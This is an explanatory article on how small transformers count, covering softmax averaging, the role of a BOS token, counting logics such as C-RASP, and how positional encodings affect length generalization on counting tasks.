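# How Small Transformers Count: Attention Averaging, Positional Signals and the Combination of Head Outputs

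## Counting tasks and the parts of a small transformer

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and computes a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each of them. A final step turns those vectors into an answer. Large language models are transformers with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, but the same architecture also works at a very small scale. Researchers who want to see how a transformer does something often build one with a layer or two and train it on a single task, such as counting. Counting is easy to state and easy to check, but *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) observes that modern transformers often fail to count reliably once sequences grow long.

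The obvious way to count is to keep a running total, adding one for each new item. A recurrent neural network, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and carries a state forward, can count this way. Chang and Bisk (2024) point out in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* that each new symbol gives such a network another step, in which it can raise the count by one. A transformer doesn't step from one symbol to the next, so it can't keep a running total in the same way. Each of its layers updates every position in the sequence at once, using only the previous layer's output.

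Suppose the running total at position 5 is 3. The total at position 6 depends on that 3, but the layer updates both positions at the same time, so position 6 can read the 3 only in the next layer. Each step of the count therefore takes one layer, and according to Shaffy and colleagues, a sequence of length L needs L − 1 layers. In *Contextual Counting*, Golkar, Bietti and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer models on sequences of 512 symbols, for which a running counter would have needed 511 layers. Shaffy and colleagues note that the argument rules out only this way of counting, because a layer can also gather information from all positions in parallel.

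### What a layer computes

A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and usually single letters or digits in counting experiments. The model uses a learned table to replace each token with a vector, called its embedding. Many models also add a positional encoding, which carries information about the token's position in the sequence. A model without one (usually called NoPE) starts with identical vectors for identical tokens.

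Only attention moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices and so gives every position a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys settle how much one position reads from another, and the value is what it reads. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, write the computation in three steps, which in slightly simplified notation are

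$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The score s compares the query at the attending position i with the key at position j, and the divisor depends only on the dimension of the key vectors. The softmax then exponentiates each score, which makes it positive, and divides by the total, so the attention weights α sum to 1. The head output o is the average of the values, weighted by α. Many transformers also apply a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and to earlier positions.

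The following example uses a head small enough to compute by hand. Its input is the four-token sequence BOS 1 0 1, where BOS ("beginning of sequence") is a special token that appears once at the start of every input. Queries, keys and values are single numbers, so the divisor is 1, and the query at the last position is 1. The keys and values below are invented.

| Token | Key | Score | Exponential of score | Attention weight | Value |
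|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 3 | 0.375 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 3 | 0.375 | 1 |

The exponentials add up to 8, so each weight is its exponential divided by 8, and the head output at the last position is 0.375 + 0.375 = 0.75.

This head gives a 1 three times the weight of a 0. If the sequence contained one more 0, the total would rise to 9 and every weight would shrink, but the ratio would stay at three to one because both weights are divided by the same total. Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues (2025), in *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?*, use this attention weight ratio to characterise heads. In a first layer without positional encodings, the ratio is fixed for each head, whatever else the input contains.

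The third position holds the 0. If its query is 0, all its scores are 0. The causal mask hides the fourth token, so the three visible tokens each get a weight of 1/3, and the head output is 1/3. Attention that gives every visible token the same weight is called uniform attention, and its output is the plain average of the visible values. Neither 0.75 nor 1/3 equals 2, the number of 1s in the sequence. Adding up the values would have given 2, but softmax divides by the total weight, so the head outputs a weighted average instead of a count.

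A layer usually has several heads, each with its own matrices, and another learned matrix merges their outputs into one vector. A residual connection then adds the layer's input back to its output, so each position keeps its own token's information along with the output of attention. The feed-forward layer follows attention and is a small network that works on each position separately. In its standard form, it applies a linear map, replaces negative results with zero and applies a second linear map. This lets it compute functions of a vector that averaging cannot.

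A transformer may apply layer normalization before attention, after it, or not at all. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so (1, 3) and (10, 30) both become (−1, 1). Learned parameters may then scale and shift the result, but they don't recover the vector's original length, which is a problem if that length encoded the count.

The last part is the read-out, which maps the final vector to an answer. In a regression read-out, the model computes a single number and rounds it to the nearest integer, so the answer is correct if the error is below one half. In a classification read-out, the model computes a score for each possible count and picks the count with the highest score.

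### Four counting tasks

The simplest task is to count one designated token. Shaffy and colleagues count the spaces in a line of text. They represent all letters by one symbol and end each input with a boundary symbol. The line "to be or" has six letters and two spaces, so the answer is 2. The model has to select the spaces, so that letters don't affect the result, and aggregate them, so that each space counts for one. The designated token never changes, so training can build the selection into the weights. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) sets a harder version, Query Count, in which the token to count is part of the question. For the sequence a a b b a c c d a, the answer is 4 for a and 2 for c. Fixed weights can no longer single out one token in advance, so the model has to compare the queried token with the others.

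In the majority task, the model decides whether a sequence contains more 1s than 0s. Zsámboki and colleagues also scatter 2s through the sequence as noise and put an equals sign after it. The correct next token is a label, 4 if the 1s outnumber the 0s and 5 otherwise, including ties. For example, the model should follow 0 2 1 1 2 = with 4 and then an end-of-sequence token.

Majority requires less than counting, because a model only has to determine which of two tallies is larger, not the exact value of either. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) studies a setting that makes the difference clear, in which a model without positional information reads noise-free sequences of 0s and 1s. Such a model produces the same attention output for all inputs of a given length with the same number of 1s, so there are at most n + 1 cases for it to distinguish at length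 n. At length 101, an exact counter has to distinguish all 102 cases, while the majority label changes only once, between fifty and fifty-one 1s. That boundary can still be a fine one, since under uniform attention the share of 1s rises from 50/101 to 51/101, a difference of about 0.01.

*Understanding Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) studies the histogram task, in which the model must output, for each position, how often that position's token occurs in the whole sequence. For [A, B, D, D, B, B] the correct output is [1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3], because A occurs once, B three times and D twice. Since which tokens to count depends on the position, the network must distinguish each position's token from different tokens, either in attention or after it.

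Golkar and colleagues add location. Their sequences consist of 0s, 1s and square brackets, and the model must give the number of 1s inside each bracketed region. For the input

`[ 0 ] [ 1 0 1 ] 0 [ 1 ] 1 [ ] 0`

the answer is [0, 2, 1, 0]. The 1 between the third and fourth regions counts for nothing. Shuffling the tokens leaves the answer to the space-counting and majority tasks as it was, whereas moving one bracket here can change it. The network therefore needs some way to mark each 1 with the region it lies in before a head can collect the right ones. Golkar and colleagues compare this to scientific measurements inside detected objects, such as counting the receptors of one type within one neuron.

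### Tallying is not counting up

In everyday speech, "counting" can mean reciting 7, 8, 9 as well as finding out how many items there are. A language model may be able to recite numbers without being able to tally anything. Chang and Bisk use research on children to distinguish the two skills. They treat knowing the ordered list of number words as a prerequisite for counting, and linking a word in the list to the size of a set as the core of counting.

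Chang and Bisk also tried to use the number sequence to teach models to count tokens. They trained models to count up to 50 identical tokens and tested them on counts from 51 to 100. The training data also included the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, so the models had seen every number they would need. Of the five treatments of position they tried, three gave perfect accuracy on counts up to 50 and the other two gave only 2%. All five gave 0% on the higher counts. Their explanation is that a model learns the number sequence by learning which token follows which, so it needs to look only at the 7 to write 8 after it.

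Work on the internals of language models fits this explanation. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) identified attention heads that turn a token into the next item of its series, such as 1 into 2, Monday into Tuesday or January into February. Their test passes one token at a time through the head and checks whether its successor scores higher than the other members of the series, so it never involves a set of items. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023), a single head passes a similar test on 90.63% of number words, compared with 2.97% for the average head.

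*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares three language models with about one billion parameters each, which continue five-item series correctly in 76% to 81% of cases. In two of them, the heads that best fit the successor pattern put at least 78% of their attention on the current token. In the third, Pythia 1B, the best candidate puts 91% on the previous token and 7% on the current one. In all three models, then, these heads read essentially one token. But counting the spaces in a line of text requires information from every space, because removing any one of them lowers the correct answer by one.

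### Why the models are so small

Shaffy and colleagues' smallest trained model has sixteen parameters, four in each of its three embeddings and four in its read-out vector. Its output depends only on how many spaces and letters the input contains, not on their order. With at most 250 spaces and letters in total, there are 31,626 combinations of these two numbers, so a computer can check them all. A counting test of a large language model can only cover a sample of the possible inputs.

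A small transformer is also small enough for researchers to set its weights by hand. Yang and colleagues collect recipes for this, from uniform averaging to arithmetic in feed-forward layers. A working recipe proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. For example, Zsámboki and colleagues write down weights with which one head, working with single numbers, solves their majority task, but they report that training from a random start seldom reaches a solution. For most of their experiments they use a larger model with 16 heads, which consistently trains to high accuracy. Each head still works in only two dimensions, so its output can be shown on a flat plot.

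A hand-written solution gives researchers something to compare a trained model with. *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers* constructs solutions to the histogram task and then looks for traces of them in models that learned it. Golkar and colleagues instead simplified the model by removing the feed-forward layer from the part that gives the answer, so that they could follow each token's contribution to the output.

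It is unclear how far these results carry over to large models. Gould and colleagues argue that if networks of different sizes and designs arrive at common internal representations, studying toy models may be the best way to understand large ones; if they do not, researchers need methods that work on large models directly. They found successor heads in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters, which favours a weak form of the first possibility. But the odd pattern in Pythia 1B is a reason not to expect the same mechanism in every model, and both findings concern counting up, not tallying.

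## Why averaging yields proportions, and how one fixed token recovers the count

A head whose query and key matrices contain only zeros attends uniformly, so each of the n visible tokens gets a weight of 1/n. Let the value be 1 for every 1 in the input and 0 for every other token, and let c be the number of 1s. The head output is

$$o = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n}\, v_j = \frac{c}{n}.$$

The count is in the numerator, but the head outputs only the quotient. Three 1s among four tokens give 0.75, and so do thirty among forty. A second uniform head can't supply the sequence length n, because counting every token would require a value of 1 at each position, and the average of n ones is 1 at any length.

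### The strings 10 and 1100

*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) uses two short strings to prove that a transformer without positional encodings or a causal mask can't count. The string 10 contains one 1 and the string 1100 contains two, but uniform attention returns 1/2 for both.

The proof also covers heads that don't attend uniformly. Take a position that holds a 0, and let a and b be the exponentials of its scores for a 0 and for a 1. If the string has n₀ zeros and n₁ ones, the 1s together receive the share

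$$\frac{n_1 b}{n_0 a + n_1 b} = \frac{b}{(n_0/n_1)\,a + b},$$

which depends on the two counts only through their ratio. A head that favours 1s three to one gives them 3/4 of its attention in the string 10 and 6/8 in the string 1100, which is the same.

Adding layers doesn't help. All the 0s start with the same vector and receive the same attention average, so they leave the first layer with the same vector, and that vector is the same for both strings. This holds for the 1s too. The residual connection, layer normalization and feed-forward layer work on each position separately, so equal vectors stay equal. The second layer then receives two kinds of vectors in the same ratio as before, so the same reasoning applies to every later layer. No read-out can therefore output 1 for the first string and 2 for the second.

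A causal mask breaks this symmetry, but only from the second layer on. Under the mask, a uniform head outputs 1 and 1/2 at the two positions of 10, and 1, 1, 2/3 and 1/2 at the four positions of 1100. The outputs at the last position are still equal, but the two lists average 3/4 and 19/24, so a second layer can distinguish the strings. The mask does not help when all the tokens in a string are identical, because the average of identical vectors is that same vector. Without positional encodings, 1, 11 and 111 therefore produce the same output at every position in every layer.

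Barbero and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5, a leading language model at the time, and found that its counts got worse quickly as sequences grew. Its most common answer was 100. The proof about 10 and 1100 can't explain this on its own, because Gemini has a causal mask. Barbero and colleagues further argue that the mask makes a model's internal vectors depend on the order of the tokens, while the correct count doesn't, so the model has to learn from data that order is irrelevant.

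### Measuring against a fixed token

A BOS token at the start of every input is enough to repair the loss. Under uniform attention, the shares become:

| Input | Share of the 1s | Share of BOS | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS 1 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| BOS 1 1 0 0 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 2 |

Softmax divides both shares by the same total, so the total cancels when one share is divided by the other. One head can output both shares if its values have two entries: (1, 0) for a 1, (0, 1) for BOS and (0, 0) for a 0. The proof from the previous section no longer applies, because the ratio of 1s to BOS tokens is now one to one in the first input and two to one in the second.

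The count can be recovered even when the head attends unevenly. In the hand-computed example BOS 1 0 1, the two 1s together received 0.75 of the attention and BOS received 0.125. The quotient is 6, three times the true count, because that head weights a 1 three times as heavily as BOS. Later weights can correct for a fixed factor like this. Any token that occurs the same number of times in every input can replace BOS, and some trained models do rely on such a bias token.

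If the head can ignore the other tokens, a single number is enough to recover the count. Suppose the head attends equally to BOS and the c matching tokens, and to nothing else. Each of these tokens then gets a weight of 1/(c + 1). If BOS has a value of 1 and every other token has a value of 0, the head outputs 1/(c + 1).

| Count c | Weight on BOS | Decimal | Gap to the next count |
|---|---|---|---|
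| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5000 | 0.1667 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.3333 | 0.0833 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 0.1000 | 0.0091 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 0.0909 | 0.0076 |

The values for counts c and c + 1 differ by 1/((c + 1)(c + 2)), so the gap shrinks roughly as the inverse square of the count. Telling 10 from 11 takes about 22 times the precision of telling 1 from 2, which limits how high one layer can count.

Yang and Chiang (2024) point out in *Counting Like Transformers* that soft attention only approximates sparse patterns, because softmax gives every token a weight above zero. Suppose each non-matching token keeps 1% of the weight of a matching one. A hundred non-matching tokens then weigh as much as one match, so BOS gets 1/(c + 2) and the count comes out one too high. Uniform attention avoids this error by moving the selection into the values. The 0s get attention but add exactly zero to the first entry of the output.

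*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language for describing transformer computations. A RASP selector specifies which positions each position reads, and the operation `selector_width` returns the number of positions selected. A head can compute this number using the 1/(c + 1) rule, by attending equally to the selected positions and to BOS. If BOS gets a weight of 0.25, the number of selected positions is 1/0.25 − 1 = 3.

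RASP's assumptions make both halves of this calculation easy. According to Yang and Chiang, its attention is average-hard: the positions with the highest score share the weight equally, and all others get exactly zero. Its feed-forward layers can compute any function, including 1/x. A standard feed-forward layer computes functions made of straight segments, so it can't compute 1/x exactly. Yang and colleagues note in their collection of recipes that it can only approximate even the product of two varying numbers.

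Recovering a bounded count doesn't require general division. The function that maps 1/(c + 1) to c only has to be correct at the attention weights that occur, so a piecewise linear function through those points is enough. The construction that Yang and colleagues give for such functions uses eleven hidden units for the counts from 0 to 10. Between 1/11 and 1/10, the function drops from 10 to 9 over a distance of about 0.009, so its slope is −110 and any error in the attention weight is multiplied by 110.

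All of this trouble comes from the division in softmax. Unnormalized linear attention leaves out both the exponential and the division:

$$o_i = \sum_j (q_i \cdot k_j)\, v_j .$$

Linear attention that does not divide by the sum of the weights outputs the sum of the values when every product of query and key is 1. This sum is 1 for the string 10 and 2 for the string 1100. The head works without a BOS token, and neighbouring counts stay 1 apart however large they get. But the output grows without limit as the input grows, whereas a softmax average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged. Some versions of linear attention do divide by the sum of the weights, so their output is a proportion again.

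### Comparing counts without recovering them

The majority task doesn't require the model to undo the division. Let the value be +1 for a 1, −1 for a 0 and 0 for anything else. Uniform attention then returns

$$\frac{n_1}{n} - \frac{n_0}{n} = \frac{n_1 - n_0}{n}.$$

Since n is positive, this has the same sign as n₁ − n₀, so a read-out that depends only on the sign gives the right label. The strings 10 and 1100 both correctly yield 0, because both are ties. Two strings with the same proportions always have the same majority, so the task doesn't need the information that averaging discards.

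The same reasoning covers every comparison between multiples of counts, such as whether a string has more than twice as many 1s as 0s. It fails when the comparison includes a constant. For example, the strings 10 and 111000 have equal proportions, but only the second has at least three 1s. The model can again use BOS, whose share under uniform attention is 1/(n + 1). Subtracting three times that share from the share of the 1s gives (c − 3)/(n + 1), which is negative exactly when there are fewer than three 1s.

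BOS is also useful when a later layer needs the result of a comparison as a clean "true" or "false", such as 1 or 0. A feed-forward layer computes continuous functions and can't jump between them, so Yang and colleagues' recipe rises from 0 to 1 over a short interval of width ε. If ε is 0.01 and the 1s lead by one in an input of 199 tokens plus BOS, the difference is 1/200 = 0.005, which is halfway up the slope, and the recipe outputs 0.5. For any fixed ε, a lead of one will land on the slope if the input is long enough. Yang and colleagues also give a version in which ε is an input to the feed-forward layer. If the model feeds in the share of BOS, ε shrinks at the same rate as the smallest possible lead, and no difference between whole-number counts falls on the slope.

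### Counting logics

Longer statements can combine comparisons of this kind, and two groups of constructions turn such statements into transformer weights. Chiang, Cholak and Pillay (2023), in *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders*, use a first-order logic with counting quantifiers, which can express that exactly x positions have some property. Majority is then the statement that there are numbers x and y such that exactly x positions hold a 0, exactly y hold a 1, and y is greater than x. The logic can also refer to a position's remainder on division by a fixed number, for example to pick out the even positions.

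Chiang and colleagues prove that every formula in this logic has an equivalent in a simple standard form. It names some properties that a single position can have, counts the positions with each property, and imposes linear conditions on the counts. The matching network has three parts. The first computes at each position which of the properties hold. The second is one layer of uniform attention, whose output is

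$$\frac{1}{n+1}\,(x_1, \ldots, x_k, 1).$$

The final 1 comes from a special token at the start, which Chiang and colleagues call CLS and which serves the same purpose as BOS. The third part checks the linear conditions and represents "true" by a positive number and "false" by a negative one. The factor 1/(n + 1) can stay because it doesn't change the sign.

For a string with two 0s and four 1s, attention returns (2/7, 4/7, 1/7), the shares of 0s, 1s and CLS. One way to test whether a string has twice as many 1s as 0s is to take half the CLS share and subtract the distance between twice the share of 0s and the share of 1s. Here the result is positive, 1/14 − 0 = 1/14. With three 0s and three 1s, the distance is 3/7 and the result is −5/14. Since the counts are whole numbers, any violation in a string of this length makes the distance at least 1/7, so the result is always at least 1/14 away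 from zero.

Chiang and colleagues also prove a converse. Their logic can define the set of strings accepted by any transformer of this kind that works with a fixed number of digits. The two results describe different machines, though, because the network built from a formula needs more digits as the input grows, since it has to distinguish 1/(n + 1) from 0 at any length. Their transformers also have no causal mask, and their logic can't express that one position comes before another. It can't define, for instance, the set of strings with some number of 0s followed by equally many 1s.

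Yang and Chiang add the mask, so each position attends only to the tokens up to and including its own. Position i can then store C(i), the number of 1s so far, as C(i)/(i + 1). The extra 1 in the denominator counts BOS, whose own share of the average, 1/(i + 1), encodes the position. Yang and Chiang write their formulas in a logic named K_t[#] and their programs in C-RASP, a restricted variant of RASP, and prove that the two are equally expressive. Unlike RASP, C-RASP compiles exactly into transformers with softmax attention that need no positional encodings.

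### One formula, compiled step by step

One of Yang and Chiang's examples is the test for correctly matched brackets. A string passes if it has equally many opening and closing brackets and if, reading from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. The string ( ) passes, but ) ( fails because it meets only the first condition. The compiled transformer performs this test in two layers.

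| Position | Token | Share of ( so far | Share of ) so far | More ) than ( ? | Share of violations so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1/2 | 0 | no | 0 |
| 2 | ) | 1/3 | 1/3 | no | 0 |
| 3 | ) | 1/4 | 2/4 | yes | 1/4 |
| 4 | ( | 2/5 | 2/5 | no | 1/5 |

Attention in the first layer is uniform and produces the two columns of bracket shares, together with the share of BOS. The feed-forward layer then compares them. Write D for the number of closing brackets minus the number of opening ones, and ReLU for the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer computes

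$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2} + \mathrm{ReLU}(-D) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - D)}{i+1}.$$

The numerator is +1/2 when D is 1 or more and −1/2 when D is 0 or less. The layer can apply the formula without computing D itself, because it has D/(i + 1) as the difference of the two bracket shares and 1/(i + 1) as the share of BOS, and the formula still holds when every term is scaled by the same positive factor. At the four positions D is −1, 0, 1 and 0, so the results are −1/4, −1/6, 1/8 and −1/10. Only the result at position 3 is positive, which marks the violation.

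The formula tests for strictly more closing brackets. To test for at least as many, the layer has to add 1 to D. Yang and Chiang print 0.5 here, but then a tie comes out as exactly 0, which is neither true nor false.

Layer normalization removes the factor that depends on position. The construction stores every number together with its negative, so the entries at each position have a mean of zero. The feed-forward layer also gives every entry at a position the same magnitude, such as 1/8 at position 3. The standard deviation there is therefore 1/8, and dividing by it turns each entry into +1 or −1. These entries represent a truth value, and their magnitude no longer shrinks as the input gets longer.

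The drawback is that the bracket counts are lost too, because their entries also become +1 or −1. The first layer therefore has to compute at the same time whether the two counts are equal, which is true at position 4, and store the answer as a truth value.

The second layer counts the violations. It represents true as +1 and false as −1, with BOS set to false. At position 4, uniform attention averages −1, −1, −1, +1 and −1 to get −3/5. Adding 1 and halving gives 1/5, or one violation among five tokens. Because this is greater than zero, the "no violations" condition fails, and the transformer rejects the string even though the counts are equal. For ( ), the share of violations is 0 at every position, so both conditions hold and the transformer accepts.

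The number of layers depends on how deeply the counts are nested. Majority compares two direct counts and needs one layer. Matched brackets need two, because the second count runs over the results of the first comparison. Yang and Chiang show that the logic of Chiang and colleagues can't express matched brackets, so the causal mask adds expressive power.

*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that C-RASP can capture only linear conditions on token counts when the order of the tokens is irrelevant. It also shows that softmax transformers, even without positional encodings or a mask, can express conditions with products and powers of counts, such as whether the square of the number of a's is at least the number of b's. Here too, each input contains a token that occurs exactly once, a marker at the end.

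### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Parity is the task of deciding whether a token occurs an even number of times, so every additional occurrence flips the answer. Suitable weights exist for this task but are hard to find through training. Chiang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that transformers can recognise parity if their positional encodings include the position divided by the length. However, Sälzer and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental results indicating that transformers learn majority efficiently but not parity.

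Whether C-RASP can express a task isn't a reliable guide to what a model will learn either. Sälzer and colleagues report that transformers also efficiently learned conditions with squares and higher powers, which C-RASP can't express. This counts against a proposal by some researchers that C-RASP describes the tasks transformers learn efficiently.

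## Where positional information comes from and when it helps counting

A token's position equals the number of tokens up to and including that one. Under a causal mask, a head that attends uniformly divides by this number, so a model that has the position can turn the resulting proportion back into a count. The model can compute the position from the mask and a BOS token or get it from a positional encoding.

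### Position from the causal mask

In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) prove that one layer without positional encodings can compute positions. Their construction uses three entries of each token's vector. The first is 1 for every token, the second is 1 for BOS and 0 for all others, and the third starts at 0 and will hold the result.

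The key matrix reads only the first entry, so all keys are equal and every visible token gets the same score. If BOS is position 1, position t sees t tokens, and each gets a weight of 1/t. The value matrix reads only the second entry, so the value is 1 for BOS and 0 for everything else. The head output is

$$o_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \frac{1}{t}\, v_j = \frac{1}{t}\cdot 1 + \frac{t-1}{t}\cdot 0 = \frac{1}{t}.$$

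For the input BOS 1 0 1, the four outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and any other three tokens after BOS would give the same outputs. This is the 1/(c + 1) rule with every token counted as a match. A feed-forward layer with enough hidden units can then convert the output 1/t at position t into t, up to some maximum length.

Later layers can use t to compute distances. Suppose the query at position t contains the entries (1, −t) and the key at position j contains (j, 1). Their dot product is j − t, so the score is −3 when position 7 attends to position 4. Kazemnejad and colleagues use this to show that a model without positional encodings can favour nearby tokens from its second layer on.

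The construction needs BOS. Without it, the mask reveals position only if the tokens differ. Chang and Bisk tested this by training one-layer models to mark the first token of a sequence. On shuffled sequences of ten kinds of token, a model with one head, four dimensions and no positional encoding always marked the first token correctly, even at length 128 after training at length 50. Without the mask, the model marked it correctly only 4% of the time at the trained length. With the mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so its vector contains only that token, while later vectors blend several. A second layer can then use the first token as a BOS token.

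When all tokens were identical, the same kind of model never marked the first one. The same limitation explains why two of the five treatments of position in Chang and Bisk's basic counting task reached only 2% accuracy, even on counts seen in training. One used no positional encoding, and the other used rotary encoding, which changes queries and keys but leaves the values identical. Such a model gives the same answer at all 50 positions of a sequence of identical tokens, so it is right at only one of them. With a BOS token, both reached 100% on counts up to 50 but still scored 0% on higher counts.

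Language models without positional encodings also carry positional information. According to *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024), Haviv and colleagues discovered in 2022 that causal language models can work without these encodings. In 2023, Chi and colleagues gave a theoretical explanation based on freshly initialised models, in which the variance of the internal vectors is lower at later positions. Averaging should produce this pattern, since an average of many random vectors varies less than an average of a few.

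### From a proportion to a count

At the last position of BOS 1 0 1, a uniform head gives the 1s a 2/4 share of its attention. Multiplying that share by the position, 4, gives the count, 2. In general, the model has to multiply the share c/t by the position t to get the count c.

A linear read-out can't multiply the share by the position. It adds fixed multiples of its inputs, so an increase of 0.1 in the share always changes the answer by the same amount. But 0.1 of the tokens is one token at position 10 and ten tokens at position 100. The model therefore needs a nonlinear step, such as a feed-forward layer, which can approximate the product over a limited range. Any error in the share is also multiplied by the position t, so at position 100 the share must be accurate to within 0.005 for the result to round to the right integer.

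If every input has the same length and the model answers at the last position, t is a constant. Multiplying by a constant is linear, so the model needs no positional information. But it will miscount inputs of other lengths. For example, a model that has learned to multiply the share by 100 will output half the true count on an input of 200 tokens.

### What an encoding does to equal weighting

The share is right only if the head gives matching tokens equal weight wherever they are. Without positional encodings, this happens in the first layer because identical tokens have identical keys. Different positional encodings change the scores in different ways. In the table, position t attends to position j, and the formulas omit the divisor that depends on the key dimension.

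| Encoding | What it does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Adds a position vector p to each token embedding e | W_Q(e_t + p_t) · W_K(e_j + p_j) |
| Rotary (RoPE) | Rotates queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position | q_t · R((j − t)θ) k_j |
| ALiBi | Subtracts a penalty proportional to distance | q_t · k_j − m(t − j) |
| T5 relative bias | Adds a learned number that depends on distance | q_t · k_j + b(t − j) |

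With absolute encodings, the attention score expands into four terms. One compares token with token, and the other three involve positions. Training can remove those three by finding query and key matrices that map the position vectors to zero, and the head then gives matching tokens equal weight. The position vectors are either learned, in which case none exist beyond the chosen maximum position, or computed from sines and cosines, which are defined at every position.

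Rotary encoding makes the attention score depend on distance even when the tokens match. Suppose a two-dimensional query and key point in the same direction before rotation, their dot product is 2, and the rotation is 0.1 radians per position. A match at the current position then scores 2, while a match ten positions back scores 2 cos(1), or about 1.08. After the exponential, the nearer match gets about 2.5 times the weight of the farther one. Larger heads rotate each pair of dimensions at a different speed, and slower rotation reduces the difference without removing it.

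A head with a query of zero avoids the problem, since rotating a zero vector doesn't change it. The head attends uniformly and can select the 1s through their values. This works when the token to count is always the same, but a head that must compare the current token with earlier ones needs a nonzero query.

ALiBi affects even a head with a zero query, because its penalty doesn't depend on the query. In a model with eight heads, the penalty per position, m, ranges from 1/2 in the steepest head to 1/256 in the flattest. In the steepest head, a match ten positions back gets less than 1% of the weight of a match at the current position. The combined weight of all matches is at most about 2.5 times that of one at the current position, so the head's output is nearly the same for ten consecutive matches as for twenty. In the flattest head, a match ten positions back keeps 96% of its weight.

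The T5 bias is named after the language model in which it was first used. It allows equal weighting because training can make the learned numbers equal for all distances.

### Testing encodings on longer inputs

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared these four encodings with no encoding at all, using models of about 107 million parameters. The ten tasks included copying, addition, sorting and parity. For most tasks, the models trained on lengths up to 20 and were tested on lengths up to 40. On longer inputs, the models without encodings ranked first on average, followed closely by T5's bias, then ALiBi, with rotary and absolute encodings doing poorly. The models without encodings had attention patterns most like those of the T5 models, so they had apparently learned to use distances. But the ranking averages over many kinds of task, and only a variant of copying that repeats a single token is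 close to pure counting.

Work from the following year qualified the result. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* describes these models' ability to handle longer inputs as extremely weak, though slightly better than with explicit encodings. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) finds, both in theory and in experiments, that absolute encodings work better than no encoding. It attributes the difference to training, because the 2023 models were not trained on the encodings of the later positions used in the test. It also argues that 1/t is weaker than the positional information available from absolute encodings. One reason is that 1/100 and 1/101 differ by only about 0.0001, while training can make two absolute position vectors as different as it needs to.

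Chang and Bisk removed the problem of unseen positions by numbering each sequence from a random starting point, so that training covered every position number. They compared no encoding, sinusoidal and learned absolute encodings, rotary encoding, and a method that reserves one entry of the vector for a single number representing the position. They did not test ALiBi. Their models had one, two or four layers. Besides the basic task, they used several others, including these four:

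- In the helper-token task, the model sees up to 100 copies of b but only 50 copies of a in training, and then has to count up to 100 copies of a.
- In the shifted-start task, the input begins with a number from which the count continues. After 20, the answers for a a a are 21, 22 and 23. The model thus sees the numbers up to 100 but never more than 50 tokens.
- In the modular task, it gives the remainder of the count on division by 10.
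- In the selective task, the sequence mixes ten kinds of token, and each position gives the number of times its own token has occurred so far.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers at positions beyond the trained length. The transformers have four layers, and each figure is the best of five training runs. The last column gives results for a one-layer LSTM, a recurrent network with learned gates that control what its state keeps.

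| Task | No encoding | Sinusoidal | Learned absolute | Rotary | Single number | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper token | 100 | 72 | 69 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Shifted start | 46 | 49 | 52 | 99 | 84 | 100 |
| Modular | 12 | 100 | 100 | 12 | 12 | 100 |
| Selective | 100 | 100 | 100 | 53 | 98 | 100 |

No encoding worked for every task. Taking the best of five runs also makes some encodings look better than their typical performance. On the shifted-start task, the single-number encoding reached 84% in its best run, but its median was 31%. Chang and Bisk later noticed a flaw in the helper-token task. They had reused the format of the shifted-start task, so every input began with the same number, which could serve as a BOS token. This gave the models without encodings an aid that they lacked in the basic task.

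Only the shifted-start task requires a model to count larger numbers of tokens than it saw in training. Models with rotary encoding reach a median accuracy of 97% on it, but only for moderate increases in length. Models trained on 50 tokens were 99% accurate on sequences of up to 100 tokens but 22% accurate on sequences of up to 200. Chang and Bisk know of no general way for a transformer to solve the task, and they consider the problem of unseen counts unsolved.

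Selective counting is less demanding because test sequences are longer than training sequences, but no token occurs more than ten times in either. The best method Chang and Bisk identify starts by finding the first token, then attends equally to that token and to every copy of the current one. Later computation converts 1/n and k/n into k, where n is the number of tokens so far and k is the count.

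Position vectors make it harder for attention to weight matching tokens equally. With two layers, models without position encodings reached 94%, compared with 33% for sinusoidal and 14% for learned absolute encodings. An explicit BOS token removes the need to find the first token. When Chang and Bisk added one, a single layer reached at least 98% with every encoding except rotary, which reached 68%. They also measured how much the attention score between two given tokens changed with position. It changed most under rotary encoding, which is consistent with that encoding's failure to weight matching tokens equally.

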